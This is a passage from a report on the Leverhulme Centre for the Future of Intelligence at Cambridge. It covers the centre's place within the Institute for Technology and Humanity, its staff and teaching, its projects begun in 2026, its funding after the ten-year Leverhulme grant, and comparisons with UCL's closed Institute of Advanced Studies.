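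Peters studies how the design of technology affects people's wellbeing and their sense of control over their choices. In 2023 she was already an associate director at CFI and also spent two days a week at the Imperial College spoke. The two appointments therefore brought in only one new person, though the centre gave a lectureship to somebody it might otherwise have lost. Caviola studies moral psychology and the effects of AI on society. His appointment added expertise that CFI had less of, since much of its work on public attitudes had come from philosophers and literary scholars.

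Teaching has also changed the work of existing staff. By November 2025 the centre's staff page listed five teaching fellows, and several research fellows were also listed as student advisors. Caviola is now also director of admissions. Reading applications and advising students takes time that the first postdoctoral researchers could spend on their projects, but teaching also gives staff work that continues when a research grant ends.

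### The institute above the centre

The university launched ITH on 21 November 2023 to bring together CFI, CSER and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA). CHIA, the newest of the three, dates from July 2022 and received money from Google, according to ITPro's *Google and the University of Cambridge deal looks to pioneer responsible AI*. Its researchers build AI systems, whereas most people at the other two centres study the effects of technology. One CHIA doctoral student was developing software to help people with severe disabilities type with their eyes.

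Each centre kept its own subject and degrees:

| | CFI | CSER | CHIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The nature, ethics and effects of AI | Risks of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation | AI designed around human needs |
| Degrees | MSt in AI Ethics and Society; MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms; PhD in AI and Society | MPhil and PhD in Global Risk and Resilience | MPhil and PhD in Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence |
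| Subjects of the lecturers announced in 2025 | Ethical design; social science of AI | Infectious disease and health security; AI and democratic institutions | Cognitive science; trustworthy AI |

The institute's three centres share mostly administration. They have the same address in Mill Lane, and one institute manager oversees their budgets, recruitment, committees and buildings. The institute spends about £6 million a year across all three centres, according to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026). That is about six times the annual value of CFI's core grant.

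When it launched, the Institute for Technology and Humanity described itself as a "useful umbrella structure" for centres that would continue their own work, and they have done so. The university planned major research on the lessons of Covid-19, the misuse of generative AI and AI that responds to emotions, but it did not merge the centres' staff into a single department. Students still apply to a course run by one of the centres, not to a general degree in technology and humanity.

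ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, one of Cambridge's large groups of faculties, and ITH's manager reports to the School's deputy secretary. The School therefore has a centre that builds machine-learning systems, and CFI has technical colleagues without having moved to the engineering department. Anna Korhonen, CHIA's director at the launch, wanted people trained in the humanities to influence how engineers develop AI. Humanities researchers might have had to spend more time defending their methods in an engineering faculty. But researchers in the School who need expensive computing have to compete for support with subjects that mainly need libraries and teaching staff.

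CFI's main gain was probably permanence. An institute with degrees, lecturers and a management structure can continue under any donor, which is harder for a centre named after its funder once that funder stops paying. But the university has not promised to keep all three centres in the institute.

### The disappearance of the Oxford spoke

By November 2025 the centre's staff page named only two spokes, Imperial College London and Berkeley, and gave no reason for the change.

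The most likely explanation is that the Future of Humanity Institute, whose director Nick Bostrom had led the Oxford spoke, closed on 16 April 2024. But a CFI job advert from June 2025, 14 months after the closure, still named Oxford as a partner, and so did the centre's entry in Mapping the Arts and Humanities, a national directory, last edited in July 2026. Both probably repeat old wording, since organisations often copy a standard description for years. However, the Centre for Science and Policy names the Oxford Martin School as the partner, and that school still exists. The two universities could therefore have kept the spoke going under someone else, so neither the date nor the cause is certain.

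The loss affected some of CFI's original subjects more than others. Researchers at Oxford had done much of the technical work on value alignment, though Berkeley remains a partner in that field. Peters's work at Imperial was closer to design and engineering practice. The hub-and-spoke arrangement has therefore survived, but with less connection to the group most closely associated with superintelligence.

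### Rachel Adams and the projects of 2026

Rachel Adams, the executive director, is also a research professor at the centre, and Cave, the academic director, also co-directs ITH. Adams founded the Africa-based Global Center on AI Governance and wrote *The New Empire of AI: The Future of Global Inequality*. She helped lead the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, according to Globethics' *Rachel Adams*, and her research covers human rights, gender and the legacy of colonialism, particularly in Africa.

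CFI had already studied how people outside the West imagine AI, but Adams has also written policy for governments there. For a country that imports nearly all its AI, the urgent questions may be who owns the systems, who profits from local data and whether the products work in local languages. None of the founders had made global inequality central to CFI's work. Her appointment suggests that CFI will focus on it more, although a director's research is only a rough guide to what a centre's staff will study.

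CFI's fees are in tension with this concern. An overseas student pays 50% more than a home student for the MSt and has to travel to Cambridge four times. An official in Nairobi who wants to regulate AI would find this much harder to afford than a manager at a technology company in California. Bursaries can help some people, but the centre needs students who can pay if the degree is to support its staff.

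The largest new project announced in 2026 is probably the Digital Wellbeing Observatory. Drage, Peters and Tomasz Hollanek will spend five years studying how the British public use digital technology and how it affects their wellbeing, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity. They plan national surveys and workshops in rural, industrial and urban areas, and will publish an annual report with recommendations for schools, mental-health services, designers and policymakers.

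Repeated surveys could fill a gap in CFI's earlier work. *Scary Robots* recorded what people thought at one point in time, before most of them had used a chatbot. Surveying the public over several years can show whether opinions change as the technology does. If the researchers return to the same people, they can also see whether those who use AI more become happier or lonelier, though they would still have to separate cause from effect.

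Virgin Media O2, a large broadband and mobile company, is paying for the Observatory. The University of Cambridge's *Virgin Media O2 supports new Digital Wellbeing Observatory at Cambridge* calls the gift generous but does not give the amount. The company's chief executive, Lutz Schüler, said that many people feel they are not fully in control of how they use technology. The company earns its money by connecting people to the internet. This funding does not make the research unreliable, but the researchers should publish all their questions and results, including any that are inconvenient for an internet provider. A recommendation that people spend less time online would be good evidence of their independence.

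Caviola leads another new project, on the "moral psychology of digital minds". It examines how people judge the moral standing of AI systems, for instance whether they think mistreating one would be wrong. Researchers can study these beliefs without deciding whether any machine is conscious. CFI's founders had included the rights of machines in one of their first projects, but mainly as a philosophical question.

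### Where the money comes from now

Ten years from the opening ended in October 2026, though the Trust may have given the centre longer to spend the grant. The main sources of income that can be compared with it are these:

| Source | Amount | Average per year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme core grant | £10 million over ten years | £1 million | The centre itself, at four universities |
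| Stiftung Mercator | €1.9 million for Cambridge over five years | €380,000 | Desirable Digitalisation |
| MSt fees | £1.6 million to £2.4 million for a cohort of 65 | The same, if a cohort starts every year | Teaching, before any division within the university |
| Virgin Media O2 | Not announced | Unknown | Digital Wellbeing Observatory |

These figures do not give CFI's own annual budget, because ITH's £6 million also covers two other centres and the fee totals do not show how much reaches CFI. It is therefore unclear from them whether the centre has more or less to spend than in 2016.

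The centre is still seeking money, and the University of Cambridge invites donors and companies to support it through an online fundraising page. General donations could partly replace the core grant, because the directors could spend them on subjects that no funder had asked for. Project grants require an outside funder to approve the idea first. Student fees are more flexible in theory, but the centre must keep offering courses that people will pay for.

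Price started seven projects at once, including some in which no company or government had an obvious interest. That would be hard to repeat with the funding sources in the table. A broadband company has a reason to fund research on digital wellbeing, but much less reason to pay a philosopher to ask whether an AI that rewrites its own software would keep its goals.

The Leverhulme Trust will invite applications for its five new centres in February 2027. As in 2015, any subject is eligible, and Glasgow expects to be able to lead only one bid. If the same limit applies to Cambridge, CFI's supporters would have to win an internal competition before they could apply to the Trust. They would also need to explain why the Trust, which values new ideas, should fund the same centre twice.

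### What the university gives and what it costs

Unlike a think tank, CFI can teach students for Cambridge degrees, which brings it income and trained people. The university's name helps its graduates and researchers get a hearing. The name also makes long grants easier to obtain. The Leverhulme Trust funded CFI for ten years, and Stiftung Mercator and Virgin Media O2 have each committed to five. In five years, researchers can run a proper series of surveys or visit partners in several countries, which they couldn't do on a six-month contract for a government department.

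These advantages do not give most researchers secure jobs. In early 2026 all three of ITH's advertised vacancies were fixed-term, according to the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Institute for Technology and Humanity vacancies*: an assistant professorship in CSER's field, a part-time administrative post and the two-year postdoctoral job on Caviola's project. The permanent vacancy that summer was for the institute's manager. Someone on a two-year contract may need to spend much of the second year applying for the next job, just when the research is producing results.

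The evidence is mixed on whether CFI hires slowly, as universities are reputed to do. CFI's *Assistant Professorship in Social Science of AI* gives a closing date of 2 February 2025 for the social science post and a start date of 1 September. Seven months is normal for a lecturer who begins with the academic year, though AI companies may release several new models in that time. The timetable for the postdoctoral job on digital minds was much shorter. The university advertised the job on 6 February 2026, closed applications 16 days later and wanted the researcher to start in May.

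Many people who worked at CFI have left for other institutions, and the centre lists the universities of Toronto, Glasgow and Oxford and the London School of Economics among their destinations. Jess Whittlestone left academic research to lead AI policy work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises the government on extreme risks. CFI lost one of the few people who had worked on both the ethics of present systems and long-term risk, but she had wanted research to influence decisions, and at the think tank she could advise officials as her main job.

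Such departures weaken the centre but sometimes serve its purpose. Price had hoped to create a community of researchers, and a community grows when its members take the subject elsewhere. The directors still have to replace those who leave, and a new researcher can read Whittlestone's papers but lacks her contacts in government and her knowledge of how earlier projects went wrong.

Companies compete with CFI for staff. Henry Shevlin, an associate director who led CFI's educational programme, joined Google DeepMind as a philosopher in May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new 'Philosopher' role*. He works there on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and preparation for artificial general intelligence. He arranged to keep teaching and doing research at CFI part-time. Students can learn from someone who sees how a leading company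 works, and DeepMind gets advice from a philosopher with an academic post. But the arrangement creates a conflict of interest whenever CFI assesses DeepMind's products or the laws that apply to them, so colleagues without ties to the company should make those assessments.

A university can also choose to close a centre. In February 2026 University College London (UCL) announced that it would disband its Institute of Advanced Studies at the end of July because the institute was "not sustainable" in its current form. The announcement compared the institute to an unprotected island in "a sea of hard facts and numbers". UCL had founded it in 2015, a year before CFI opened, to bring together researchers from the arts, humanities and other fields. It had several dozen research fellows but only a few permanent academics, and it housed more than 20 research centres and networks, according to Times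 Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026).

CFI and UCL's institute were similar in age, and both depended on people in temporary posts. CFI has a narrower subject, which companies and governments are eager to understand, and its course has four applicants for every place. UCL's institute offered conversation between disciplines, which is valuable but hard to express as a budget figure. Without the institute's accounts, nobody outside UCL can tell whether more fee income would have saved it.

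Even if applications halved, the MSt would still have two applicants for each place, so falling demand poses little immediate danger to CFI. A larger fall would be serious because the centre now needs student fees to help pay for work that the Leverhulme Trust once funded without requiring any teaching. As long as students keep enrolling, Cambridge would lose income by closing CFI. The institute at UCL did not get this protection from research alone.
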